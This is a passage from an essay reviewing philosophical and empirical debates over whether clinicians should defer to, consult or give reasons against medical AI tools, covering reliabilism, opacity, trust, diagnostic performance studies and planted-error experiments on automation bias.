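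The best answer is probably that a potassium result leaves most of the decisions to the clinician. She still has to decide what caused it, what to give and how fast, and she can explain all of this to the patient. A tool that displays "septic" and lists the treatments settles much of this for her. Pozzi and colleagues do write about complying with a "recommendation", and a laboratory value isn't one. But then the harm depends on how much of the decision the output settles, as well as on whether she can check it.

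Rooksby's point that users can act on an output they don't believe rests on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. Belief is a strong sense that something is true, while acceptance is a decision to use it as a premise in reasoning and acting, whatever one feels. In Rooksby's example, a worker in an airport control tower has seen a plane heading towards a runway that the computer system lists as clear. The worker may believe her eyes and still accept that the runway is clear, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. If this ends in disaster, her defence is that deferring was rational, not that she had no choice.

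Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance helps the 2025 argument. A duty to believe an output would be very odd, because people can't believe things on command, but they can have a duty to accept one, because they decide whether to accept it. Rooksby grants that someone in a niche may have no reasonable alternative.

Her example is less convincing as a case of rational deference. A controller who has seen a plane heading for the runway has evidence that the system may lack, and telling an incoming pilot to circle again delays the landing by only a few minutes. The system's good general record is not enough to justify landing the plane. The same applies to a doctor who has just noticed something at the bedside that is not in the electronic record.

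Rooksby's other main objection is about discretion. In van den Hoven's French case, the computer reported the car as stolen but gave no instruction to shoot. On the account Rooksby adopts, ignorance excuses someone only if she couldn't have avoided the act, given her ignorance, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. The officers may have had no way to find out that the car wasn't stolen, but assuming they had less deadly options, they are answerable for shooting.

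*Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that, for many philosophers, moral responsibility depends on control over an action and sufficient understanding of it and its likely consequences. An opaque tool weakens a clinician's understanding, but she still has control if she has discretion. With a sepsis score, for instance, she still chooses the drug, the dose and whether to call intensive care.

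A risk estimate leaves clinicians more discretion than a recommended treatment does, and Rooksby concedes that users may have no real choice when a system issues orders and there is no reasonable alternative. Pozzi and colleagues say roughly the same about some life-critical settings. So the disagreement is more about how often clinicians are in this position than about the principle. Even when they are, van den Hoven's original conclusion doesn't follow. Only someone who can answer for her actions can have a duty to comply, so a doctor who complies is answerable for doing so, though she may be unable to give the family the reasons they want.

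### Computational reliabilism

Rooksby mostly assumes that relying on expert systems is justified. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to show why. Under their view, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't know how that process works. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. If dose-AI is reliable, staff are justified in trusting that a given dose is right, even though no one can follow the calculation.

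A useless program might of course get its first ten doses right by luck. The formal definition, which comes from earlier work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations, compares the two situations:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process whose first results were right by luck)

This inequality is nearly trivial, since a reliable process is by definition more likely to be right next time. The hard part is showing that a particular tool is reliable.

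Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence that a tool is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and then with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the developers' simplifications. The other two are the tool's history of successes and failures in use and the judgement of experts in the field. For medicine, Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert judgement, partly because a tool's reliability varies between institutions. They note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

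Reliabilism therefore doesn't justify trusting a tool just because the hospital has bought it, as with the Epic Sepsis Model before its independent test. It also makes the doctor's justification depend largely on other people. She won't have read the validation study during a night shift, so she relies on the tool and on the colleagues who tested it, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another.

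Durán and Jongsma argue that opacity need not defeat this justification. By opacity they mean that if someone halted the program halfway through, no human could work out what state it was in, how it got there or what it would do next. The usual remedy is to add a second program that displays what the first one responds to, such as the size, shape and colour of a mole. But then the doctor has to trust the second program, which may have ignored variables that matter and which she can't check any better than the first. A heat map might convince her that she understands a diagnosis without giving her any grounds for thinking so. Durán and Jongsma conclude that the grounds for relying on an algorithm have to come from outside it, from tests and from its record.

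This seems right about explanations that developers add afterwards, but it doesn't work against tools simple enough to read directly, such as a score that adds one point for each of five findings. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Durán and Jongsma criticise, wants medicine to use such interpretable models. The paper is also unclear about how much transparency matters. It claims that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. The first claim fits the rest of the argument better.

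Durán and Jongsma also think critics hold software to a higher standard than anything else in a hospital. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though most couldn't fully explain how the scanners work. People usually accept the reasons a human expert gives after making a decision, though these may not be why she made it.

*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* argues that doctors who rely on machine learning often lack knowledge. A reliabilist could probably concede this without losing much, because a justified belief about the patient's risk is enough for weighing treatment against waiting.

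### Treatments whose mechanism is unknown

Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue against a general demand that medical machine learning be explainable. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What can artificial intelligence learn from medicine?*, build on his argument and quote his description of medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that patients who take a drug tend to get better, but have no good theory of why and can't see the mechanism. They rely instead on testing drugs on patients, and London proposes treating machine learning the same way.

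Explanations can also do harm when people trust them too much. For decades, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A hospital that chose a less accurate tool because its doctors could understand it might make a similar mistake, and diagnoses would be missed as a result. Doctors may make better use of a tool they understand, but a hospital would have to test that too.

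If software is like a drug, showing that it is reliable takes more evidence than it might seem. London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued that a drug is not a treatment by itself. Developing a treatment means finding out which dose helps which patients, on what schedule and with what result, and outside those limits the same drug may be useless or dangerous. Ratti and Zuchowski apply this to software. They distinguish a tool's reliability where it was developed from its reliability in a new setting, and evidence of the first is not enough to establish the second. To judge whether its own conditions are similar enough, a hospital also needs to know details such as the intended users and equipment, and which patients the training data came from.

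Their discussion also suggests that opacity does more damage than Durán and Jongsma allow. Suppose a system learned early in the pandemic to recognise COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, these symptoms become less typical and the system becomes less accurate. Someone who knew which symptoms it used could predict this. With an opaque system, staff may find out only when it starts making mistakes. A good record justifies belief only as long as conditions stay the same, and opacity makes it harder to tell when they have changed.

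Another important difference is that a drug trial compares patients who received the drug with patients who didn't, whereas most studies of diagnostic tools measure accuracy. A good trial result is therefore a reason to give the drug, but a good accuracy result shows only that the predictions were right, not that patients do better when doctors act on them. A closer equivalent to a drug trial would give the tool to some clinicians and not to others, then compare how their patients fared. Ratti and Zuchowski take the many calls for such randomised trials as a sign that people already accept London's comparison. Patients may also want more from their doctor than good results, and Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, discusses how untraceable recommendations might alter the relationship between doctor and patient.

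### Whether doctors should defer to a better tool

On a stronger version of this view, a doctor ought to follow a tool that is more accurate than she is even when she disagrees with it, because the tool is more likely to be right. Suppose that a doctor and a tool each judge whether 100 patients have a certain disease. The tool is right about 90 of them and the doctor about 80, and they disagree about 20. Since the answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the tool must be right in 15 of those cases and the doctor in 5.

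The pattern doesn't depend on these particular figures. If a is the tool's accuracy and d is the doctor's:

share of cases where only the tool is right − share where only the doctor is right = a − d

So whenever the tool is more accurate overall, it is also right in most of the disagreements. A doctor who always overrules it gets 80 patients right, and one who always defers gets 90. But a doctor who could pick out the five cases where she is right would get 95. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overruling the tool helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it.

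The argument is therefore good against a doctor who merely feels that the tool is wrong, but much weaker against one who can say what the tool has missed, like the doctor whose patient had told her about his bad experiences with blood thinners. It also assumes that someone has measured the doctor's accuracy and the tool's on the same kind of patient, which is rare outside research.

Language models may now match medical experts, at least at diagnosis from written records. As recently as 2021, Durán and Jongsma wrote that automated systems had not equalled an expert's knowledge and experience. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested models from OpenAI's o1 series in six experiments, with hundreds of physicians as the baseline. Five used written cases and mainly tested o1-preview, a model from September 2024.

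The hardest cases were 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities in 78% of them and ranked it first in 52%. Some cases might have been in its training data, but it did not do significantly worse on those published after the training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% for earlier cases).

o1-preview outperformed physicians most in deciding what to do next for a patient. On five cases testing this, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary resources and 41% for those who could also consult GPT-4. Raters gave the model's written reasoning full marks in 78 of 80 instances, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (the senior doctors in a US hospital).

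Some other results were less clear. On the six cases from the earlier GPT-4 trial, o1-preview's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians without a model. But with so few cases, the difference could have been anywhere from slightly below zero to about 41 percentage points. The model was also not significantly better than physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which may matter more for safety than the overall score.

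The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The newer o1 model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses from the written record as it stood at three points in the patient's stay. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and usually said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

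| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model had a significant advantage at the two earlier stages, when doctors have the least information and often the least time. Doctors would also find it hardest to check the model's suggestions under these conditions, so the finding supports the Delft argument as well as deference.

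Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, took the emergency result to mean that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world", according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The data came unedited from hospital records, but the task was less realistic. Like the model, the physicians in the comparison worked only from text, so they couldn't see how ill a patient looked or hear the patient's breathing. The paper itself points out that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with who needs help first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and want trials in actual care.

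The researchers have also become more cautious. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an early version of the same study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. In the journal version, they dropped "superhuman" from the title and acknowledged that o1 did not always clearly improve on earlier models. But by publication, both versions of o1 had already been replaced by newer models, which the researchers expect to do at least as well.

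For now, the study seems a better reason to consult a model than to defer to it. At triage, o1's list missed the diagnosis in about a third of cases. A doctor can also add the model's suggestions to her own list and order tests that cover both, an option that the argument from 100 patients left out. By reliabilist standards, the emergency experiment is decent validation at one hospital, but it provides little evidence of how the model performs in use or at other hospitals. It also tested the model alone, whereas in the earlier trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 barely improved.

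### From a justified belief to a justified treatment

Durán and Jongsma argue that even a perfect record wouldn't settle what a doctor should do. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis in a premature baby. Among doctors who put safety first, some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because they think the side effects are acceptable only once the infection is certain. Treating at once will give some babies drugs they didn't need, and waiting will let some preventable infections develop. Both groups can believe the algorithm's output, and the data support either choice.

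The two groups disagree about the ratio of harms in the earlier threshold calculation, and making the tool more accurate can't settle that. If the baby's risk is 15%, a doctor who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as needless treatment should treat, while one who thinks it is only three times as bad should wait, though neither has misjudged the evidence.

The patient's values also matter. A tool that ranks treatments by how long patients live will mislead someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma blame this on the lack of choice rather than on opacity, since a fully transparent tool that offered only one treatment would have the same fault. They would prefer a tool that ranks several suitable treatments, with the doctor discussing the risks and side effects with the patient.

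*When is accuracy off-target?* likewise treats accuracy as only one consideration, because clinicians are accountable for helping the patient, not for being accurate. It cites a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which the clinicians who knew most about machine learning relied on a tool less than their colleagues but rated it more useful. Perhaps they found it easier to treat the tool's estimate as one piece of information among several. If so, training might help doctors accept a probability without also accepting the treatment it seems to imply.

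How well this answers Pozzi and colleagues depends on the estimated risk. At 15%, reasonable doctors can disagree about whether to treat, so a doctor may have to accept the estimate without having to treat. At 60%, she could justify waiting only if she thought needless treatment was at least one and a half times as bad as a missed case, and few doctors would think that about sepsis. Accepting the estimate would then leave her little freedom to decide against treatment.

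Where the gap is wide, Durán and Jongsma expect doctors to deliberate, but a doctor in an epistemic niche doesn't have time to. A neonatal unit could agree on a threshold in advance. A doctor who applied it at night would at least know whose judgement of the harms she was following, even if she would have chosen a different one.

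## The case that clinicians must be able to give reasons for their decisions

The night doctor can act on a threshold that the unit agreed months ago, but it won't help her much in explaining her decision to the baby's parents. On a third view of dependence, being unable to explain a decision is a serious failing even when the decision was right. A clinician answers to her patient, so she must be able to explain a decision, defend it against objections and change it if it doesn't suit the patient. A tool with an excellent record can still leave her unable to do any of this.

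### A disagreement that nobody can talk through

Funer discusses a case that Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described in 2020. A doctor is fairly confident that a patient has one disease, but an algorithm gives a different diagnosis with about equal confidence. Should she wake her superior for another opinion, or would the superior be right to be annoyed, since the algorithm had already provided a clear answer?

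When a colleague disagrees with a clinician, she can ask what he saw. He might have noticed a mark on the skin that she missed, or he might not know that the patient had just changed medication. Either answer would show them who made the mistake. People also tend to be better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own, so even a less experienced colleague can help. An opaque algorithm gives her only a label and a number. If it disagrees with her, she knows that at least one of them is wrong, but she can't find out which by asking.

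Philosophers disagree about what to do when someone equally competent disagrees with you. On the "equal weight" view, a doctor in this position should become less confident, since the other party is just as likely to be right. On the "steadfast" view, she may stick to her own judgement. Grote and Berens don't try to settle this, though they think a novice might reasonably defer.

They also think the doctor can hardly combine the two opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests a way to do it, which is to add the probabilities that the doctor and the algorithm give to each diagnosis, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Suppose she gives eczema 80% and psoriasis 20%, while the algorithm gives the reverse. The combined figure is 50% for each. But neural networks are often overconfident. If this one is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80%,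 its figure for eczema should be 40% instead of 20%, and the combined figure becomes:

(0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6

A hospital can measure how often an algorithm is right at each level of confidence, so combining the doctor's opinion with the algorithm's is more feasible than Grote and Berens suggest. But combining them doesn't explain why they disagree. The algorithm may have detected something real on the skin, in which case the doctor should examine the patient again, or it may have misread a shadow in the photograph, in which case she should take another picture.

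Not everyone regards the algorithm as a colleague. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said that a second opinion has to come from another person who looks at the data, and he put the computer's advice about an implanted defibrillator in the same category as a blood test. Some clinicians in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* did compare asking the algorithm to consulting a more expert colleague, and others compared it to consulting a less expert one.

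### Defensive practice

A doctor who follows the algorithm and turns out to be wrong can point to its record, but if she overrules it and is wrong, people will ask why she ignored it. Grote and Berens expect this to encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what they can most easily defend instead of what they think is best for the patient.

Some evidence suggests that the incentive exists. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read one version of a story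 about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harms her. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare accepting the advice with rejecting it, and find that rejection counts against the doctor only when the AI had recommended standard care. But a doctor who rejects that advice also gives an unusual dose, which people may dislike for its own sake. To isolate the effect of the AI, it helps to rearrange the American ratings by the dose the patient received:

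| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The doctor was rated about 0.4 of a point higher when the AI recommended the dose she chose, whichever dose that was. In each German group, the AI's agreement made a clear difference for only one of the two doses. Even the lowest American rating is above the midpoint of the scale, and these are opinions about one invented case, so the legal danger of overruling a tool may be fairly small.

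In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey, 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. But *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, found that radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable doing so. They had the patient's history and earlier images, while the software had only the X-ray. Clinicians are probably least likely to defer to a tool for legal protection when they have evidence it lacks and can say what that evidence is.

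### Why a patient should take a physician's word

Funer calls physicians "epistemic authorities", people whose word a patient has good reason to accept on medical matters. An authority must have accurate information and be able to use it to answer new questions that a layperson couldn't answer alone. Funer's example is COVID-19 vaccination in 2021, when reports of rare but sometimes fatal side effects worried many people. A patient could find the probabilities in a newspaper, but he went to his physician to learn what they meant for him. To help, she had to explain where the figures came from and why she had reached her view of his case.

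Funer argues that a physician's knowledge enables her to give advice but isn't enough to entitle her to advise a patient who will make his own decision. She is entitled to do so only if the patient can ask for her reasons and examine them. Funer accepts that many patients never ask, but holds that the physician must be able to answer if they do.

If a clinician adopts an opaque output that contradicts her own view, she loses her authority on that question, because her training doesn't help her interpret the output. She could instead give the patient both opinions and let him choose, but that leaves a sick person to resolve a disagreement that an expert couldn't.

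This is also Funer's answer to London's comparison of opaque tools with opaque doctors. Even if a physician's thinking is obscure, her patient can question her, see whether her answers make sense and decide whether to believe her, which he can't do with an opaque output. Funer adds that London's examples, aspirin and lithium, concern unknown mechanisms, whereas many clinical decisions also involve values. Someone deciding whether to continue life support needs to know what definition of a good outcome the recommendation is based on.

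Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that authority belongs to medicine's method of inquiry. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who thinks a doctor is an authority because she knows how to investigate a medical question and what counts as a good reason for believing an answer. They also argue that medicine looks for causes while machine learning finds correlations, so even a very accurate system should remain a tool under medicine's authority. They concede that doctors often don't know why a treatment works, but reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for instance with randomised trials.

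This contrast seems overstated, since hospitals can run randomised trials of tools too. Popowicz's idea is useful even without the contrast, because someone still has to judge whether the evidence for a tool applies to a particular patient.

### Relying on a tool and trusting a doctor

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on an AI system but can't trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but he doesn't trust her. Hatherley contrasts him with a patient in severe pain who goes to his doctor of 15 years. The patient expects the doctor to care what happens to him, and she has an obligation to try to help. Some philosophers think trust requires goodwill and others think it places an obligation on the person trusted, but an AI system has neither goodwill nor obligations.

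Patients' inability to trust AI would matter little if AI remained one more instrument, because they would trust the doctor who interpreted it. But Hatherley argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors at their main tasks, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will end up depending on something they can't trust. This may also harm patients' health, since patients who trust their doctor are more willing to reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

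A patient can still trust his doctor to choose a good tool, to notice when its advice doesn't suit him and to look after him whatever it shows. He loses this only if all she does is pass on the output. Many patients seem to want both AI and a doctor's oversight. In the survey *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 52% would accept AI that outperformed radiologists, but only 15% would let even a highly certain AI decide alone, and 91% wanted a radiologist to check its diagnosis.

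### An operation that the patient would refuse

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that a treatment should fit the patient's values and that the patient should be able to see why it does. They imagine a physician who has known a patient for thirty years and tells her to trust him about which option is best. Even if he is right and she has good reason to believe him, he has taken over a decision that belongs to her. A tool's excellent record can't solve this problem, because it too only gives her a reason to trust the recommendation.

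Suppose a 78-year-old man has a swelling in the body's main artery that could burst. A risk score estimates his chances of surviving five years with and without an operation, and the software recommends operating. He looks after his wife, who has dementia, and he wants above all to keep her at home for what will probably be her last year. He has to lift her several times a day. Recovery takes about three months, and some patients never regain their strength. The figures here are invented:

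| | Operation | No operation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after five years | 70% | 50% |
| At home and able to care for his wife after one year | 79% | 87% |

A doctor who defers to the software tells the patient that it recommends the operation and is usually right. The patient may well agree, and learn only afterwards what he has given up for a goal that isn't his. He was free to refuse, but he didn't know that he had a reason to. Grote and Berens worry about this kind of consent, where a patient agrees without knowing the rationale for a recommendation or how certain it is.

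A doctor who gives reasons tells her patient that the operation improves his chance of being alive in five years. He can then object that he isn't planning that far ahead, and she can compare his chances with and without surgery over the next year, when waiting looks better. She can also offer another scan in three months, since a growing swelling would change the comparison, and ask whether anyone else could care for his wife while he recovered. If a colleague asks why she went against the software, she can explain her decision without claiming that the score was wrong. If his wife moves into a nursing home, doctor and patient will both know that the main reason for waiting has gone.

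She could do all this without knowing how the score worked, as long as she knew what it predicted and could see the probabilities separately from the recommendation. A recommendation without the probabilities would have been much harder to use, as a case from Muralidharan and colleagues shows. Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. Her physician, Bob, favours chemotherapy. An algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how good they are) recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort.

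Bob might want to ignore the algorithm's recommendation of palliative care because its goal isn't Alice's. But the recommendation would still suit her if the algorithm made it because chemotherapy wouldn't keep her alive for six months anyway, or would cause more suffering than she could bear. Bob knows the algorithm's goal, but he doesn't know whether its recommendation counts against his plan.

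Developers could ask patients about their values and feed the answers into the tool, but Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help only up to a point, because a form that covered everything would be impossibly long and people's wishes change. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may feel differently when she learns that her daughter is pregnant. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* warns of "machine paternalism", citing Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments by length of life and not by its quality. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* suggests that some tools may instead increase patients' autonomy, as software that showed the man both rows of the table probably would.

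The argument from values is much weaker for diagnosis. *When is accuracy off-target?* points out that patients' preferences are central to choosing a treatment but not to determining what disease they have.

### Whether human experts do any better

Durán and Jongsma's complaint about double standards also counts against the third view. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate and only later come up with an explanation, which may be wrong.

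Funer replies that a patient can at least question a clinician. But if her answers are rationalisations, his questions test how well she argues rather than how she decided. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that, although nobody knows exactly how a doctor's mind works, medical training and clinical procedures constrain her judgement. This is true, but tests and regulation can constrain software in a similar way.

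Muralidharan and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that a justification doesn't need to describe how anyone reached the decision. Suppose an algorithm recommends palliative care for a man called Hal largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. That is a bad reason, but Hal loves food, and chemotherapy would give him only a few more months, with nausea and mouth sores. Palliative care is therefore right for him, and he can see why. Similarly, the nurse's hunch may lead a doctor to examine the patient, and what the doctor finds can justify treatment whether or not it caused the hunch.

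This reply weakens the third view, because software can supply reasons too. Muralidharan and colleagues welcome that idea and propose a hypothetical "Justifiable AI", in which a second program, perhaps a language model, offers arguments for the first program's recommendation. The physician would check the arguments against the medical facts, and the patient would check them against his values. Funer's contrast between a person who answers questions and an output that doesn't was accurate for the risk scores and image classifiers of 2022, but it is much less clear for language models. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, raters gave a model's written reasoning full marks far more often than that of attending physicians.

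The clinician still has to check the reasons a system gives and answer for them. A fluent argument for the wrong treatment could do a lot of harm, and whether explanations help clinicians catch errors is an empirical question. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, also point out that each member of a hospital team can normally account for their part in a decision, so that others can challenge it. If an opaque output largely determined the decision, nobody on the team can fully account for it.

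### What a demand for reasons could cost

Patients could die if doctors reject good advice because they can't see the reasons for it. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the tool was right in 15 of its 20 disagreements with the doctor. Suppose the doctor changes her mind only when she can find a reason that supports the tool's answer. She finds one in 9 of the 15 cases where the tool is right and in 1 of the 5 where it is wrong. Together with the 75 patients whom both judged correctly, she gets:

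75 + 9 + 4 = 88

The clinician gets 88 cases right, compared with 80 if she ignored the tool and 90 if she always deferred to it. She rejects four of the tool's wrong answers, but also six of its correct ones. Asking for reasons improves on deference only if she rejects more wrong answers than correct ones.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that declining without justification to use a tool shown to reduce error would be a professional failure. But they describe this as a duty to consult the tool, not to defer to it. They draw on the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must ask what can be wrong, what can be done and what should be done for this patient. A tool can help with the first two questions, but the third also depends on the patient's values.

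A duty to consult the tool doesn't settle what a doctor should do when she disagrees with its diagnosis and can't say why. Her best reason for a decision may be the tool's record. She can tell a patient, "When we disagree about cases like yours, it's right three times out of four," and he can understand that. The third view is more plausible if it requires reasons for the decision, not an account of how the software reached its output.

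Funer would also allow opaque tools for decisions that are medical in a narrow sense, but he wants more insight into how a recommendation arose as the moral weight of the decision increases. This is difficult because the weightiest decisions are sometimes the most urgent, as with a warning of circulatory failure in intensive care.

In such cases, though, justifying the treatment to the patient may be fairly easy. Most people in intensive care want to survive, so the doctor can say she acted on the warning because it gave him the best chance. He could accept that reason unless he had refused this kind of treatment, which staff can often find out in advance. This weakens the Delft argument, because a doctor who complies may still be able to justify what she did. But she still can't tell the family what set off the warning, which might even have been a faulty sensor.

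## Whether clinicians can tell when an output is wrong

If the intensive-care doctor could see that a faulty sensor had set off the warning, she would have good reason to ignore it and no duty to comply. The Delft argument therefore depends on how often clinicians can recognise a wrong output at the point of care. If they usually can, the duty covers few cases; otherwise, they depend on their tools as deeply as Pozzi and colleagues claim. The rival case for always deferring to a more accurate tool also weakens if doctors can pick out its mistakes.

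### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test whether clinicians can tell when an output is wrong by planting mistakes in a tool's advice and measuring how well the clinicians perform. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put serious mistakes into three of the six recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle mistakes that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

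Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They also ranked the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% of cases against 76.1%). Only half the cases contained a mistake, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the mistakes lowered scores on the affected cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the ChatGPT advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

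No group worked without the model, so the trial can't show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, everyone had taken it.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, did include a group without AI. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam to 111 medical students who had finished their basic courses but not yet started their main clinical rotations. One group saw no explanation, another saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw plausible-sounding explanations that led to a wrong answer. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports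 scores of 21% with no explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one.

In the group given misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation had promoted. In the group without explanations, that same option made up 25% of the wrong answers. As a share of all answers, the figures are about 64% and 20%. So the explanations steered students toward a specific wrong answer as well as confusing them.

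Correct explanations barely helped, which is odd because students who followed misleading explanations nearly two thirds of the time should have followed correct ones about as often. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option. Also, if each question had five options, the 21% score without AI is about what guessing would produce, so these students knew too little to judge an explanation. The figures come from an unedited early version of the paper and need confirmation. They are much better evidence about people who cannot check an explanation than about qualified doctors.

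Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment with specialists in 2023. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested grades that they thought came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists graded only 46% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and 20% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, every group was right about 80% of the time.

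Sánchez also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Rooksby could fairly cite this as support for her view that it matters little whether the expert is a computer.

### Errors that clinicians could have caught

The Delft argument depends on clinicians being unable to assess an output, but most of these experiments show only that clinicians failed to do so. A physician who follows a wrong output when she knew enough to spot the error shows automation bias, not dependence. Telling the two apart requires knowing how well the same clinicians perform without the tool.

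An eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which Sánchez also reviews, makes it possible to roughly separate the cancers readers missed because of the AI from those they would have missed anyway. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. It is reasonable to assume that the AI helped nobody find a cancer they would have missed alone when it had marked nothing. On that assumption, out of 100 such cancers, readers with the AI would find 39, miss 29 that they would have missed anyway, and miss 32 only because they had the AI.

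The Delft description fits the 29 well, because these readers could not have found those cancers at the time, but it doesn't fit the 32, where the readers had what they needed to disagree. These numbers are only rough estimates, since they come from ten readers and a test set deliberately full of errors, but they suggest that both problems are real and of similar size.

The 32 still suggest that being able to see the image isn't enough to tell when an output is wrong. A reader who knows about this result can't treat her lack of doubt as good evidence that a scan is clear, since she may have no doubt because the tool flagged nothing. The same probably applies to an endoscopist who sees no mark on the screen and moves the camera on.

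### Where clinicians do notice

Some doctors are much better at recognising wrong output. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere in which non-experts tended to trust wrong diagnostic advice from AI, while clinicians more often recognised the mistakes. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy stayed steady. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that physicians use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view.

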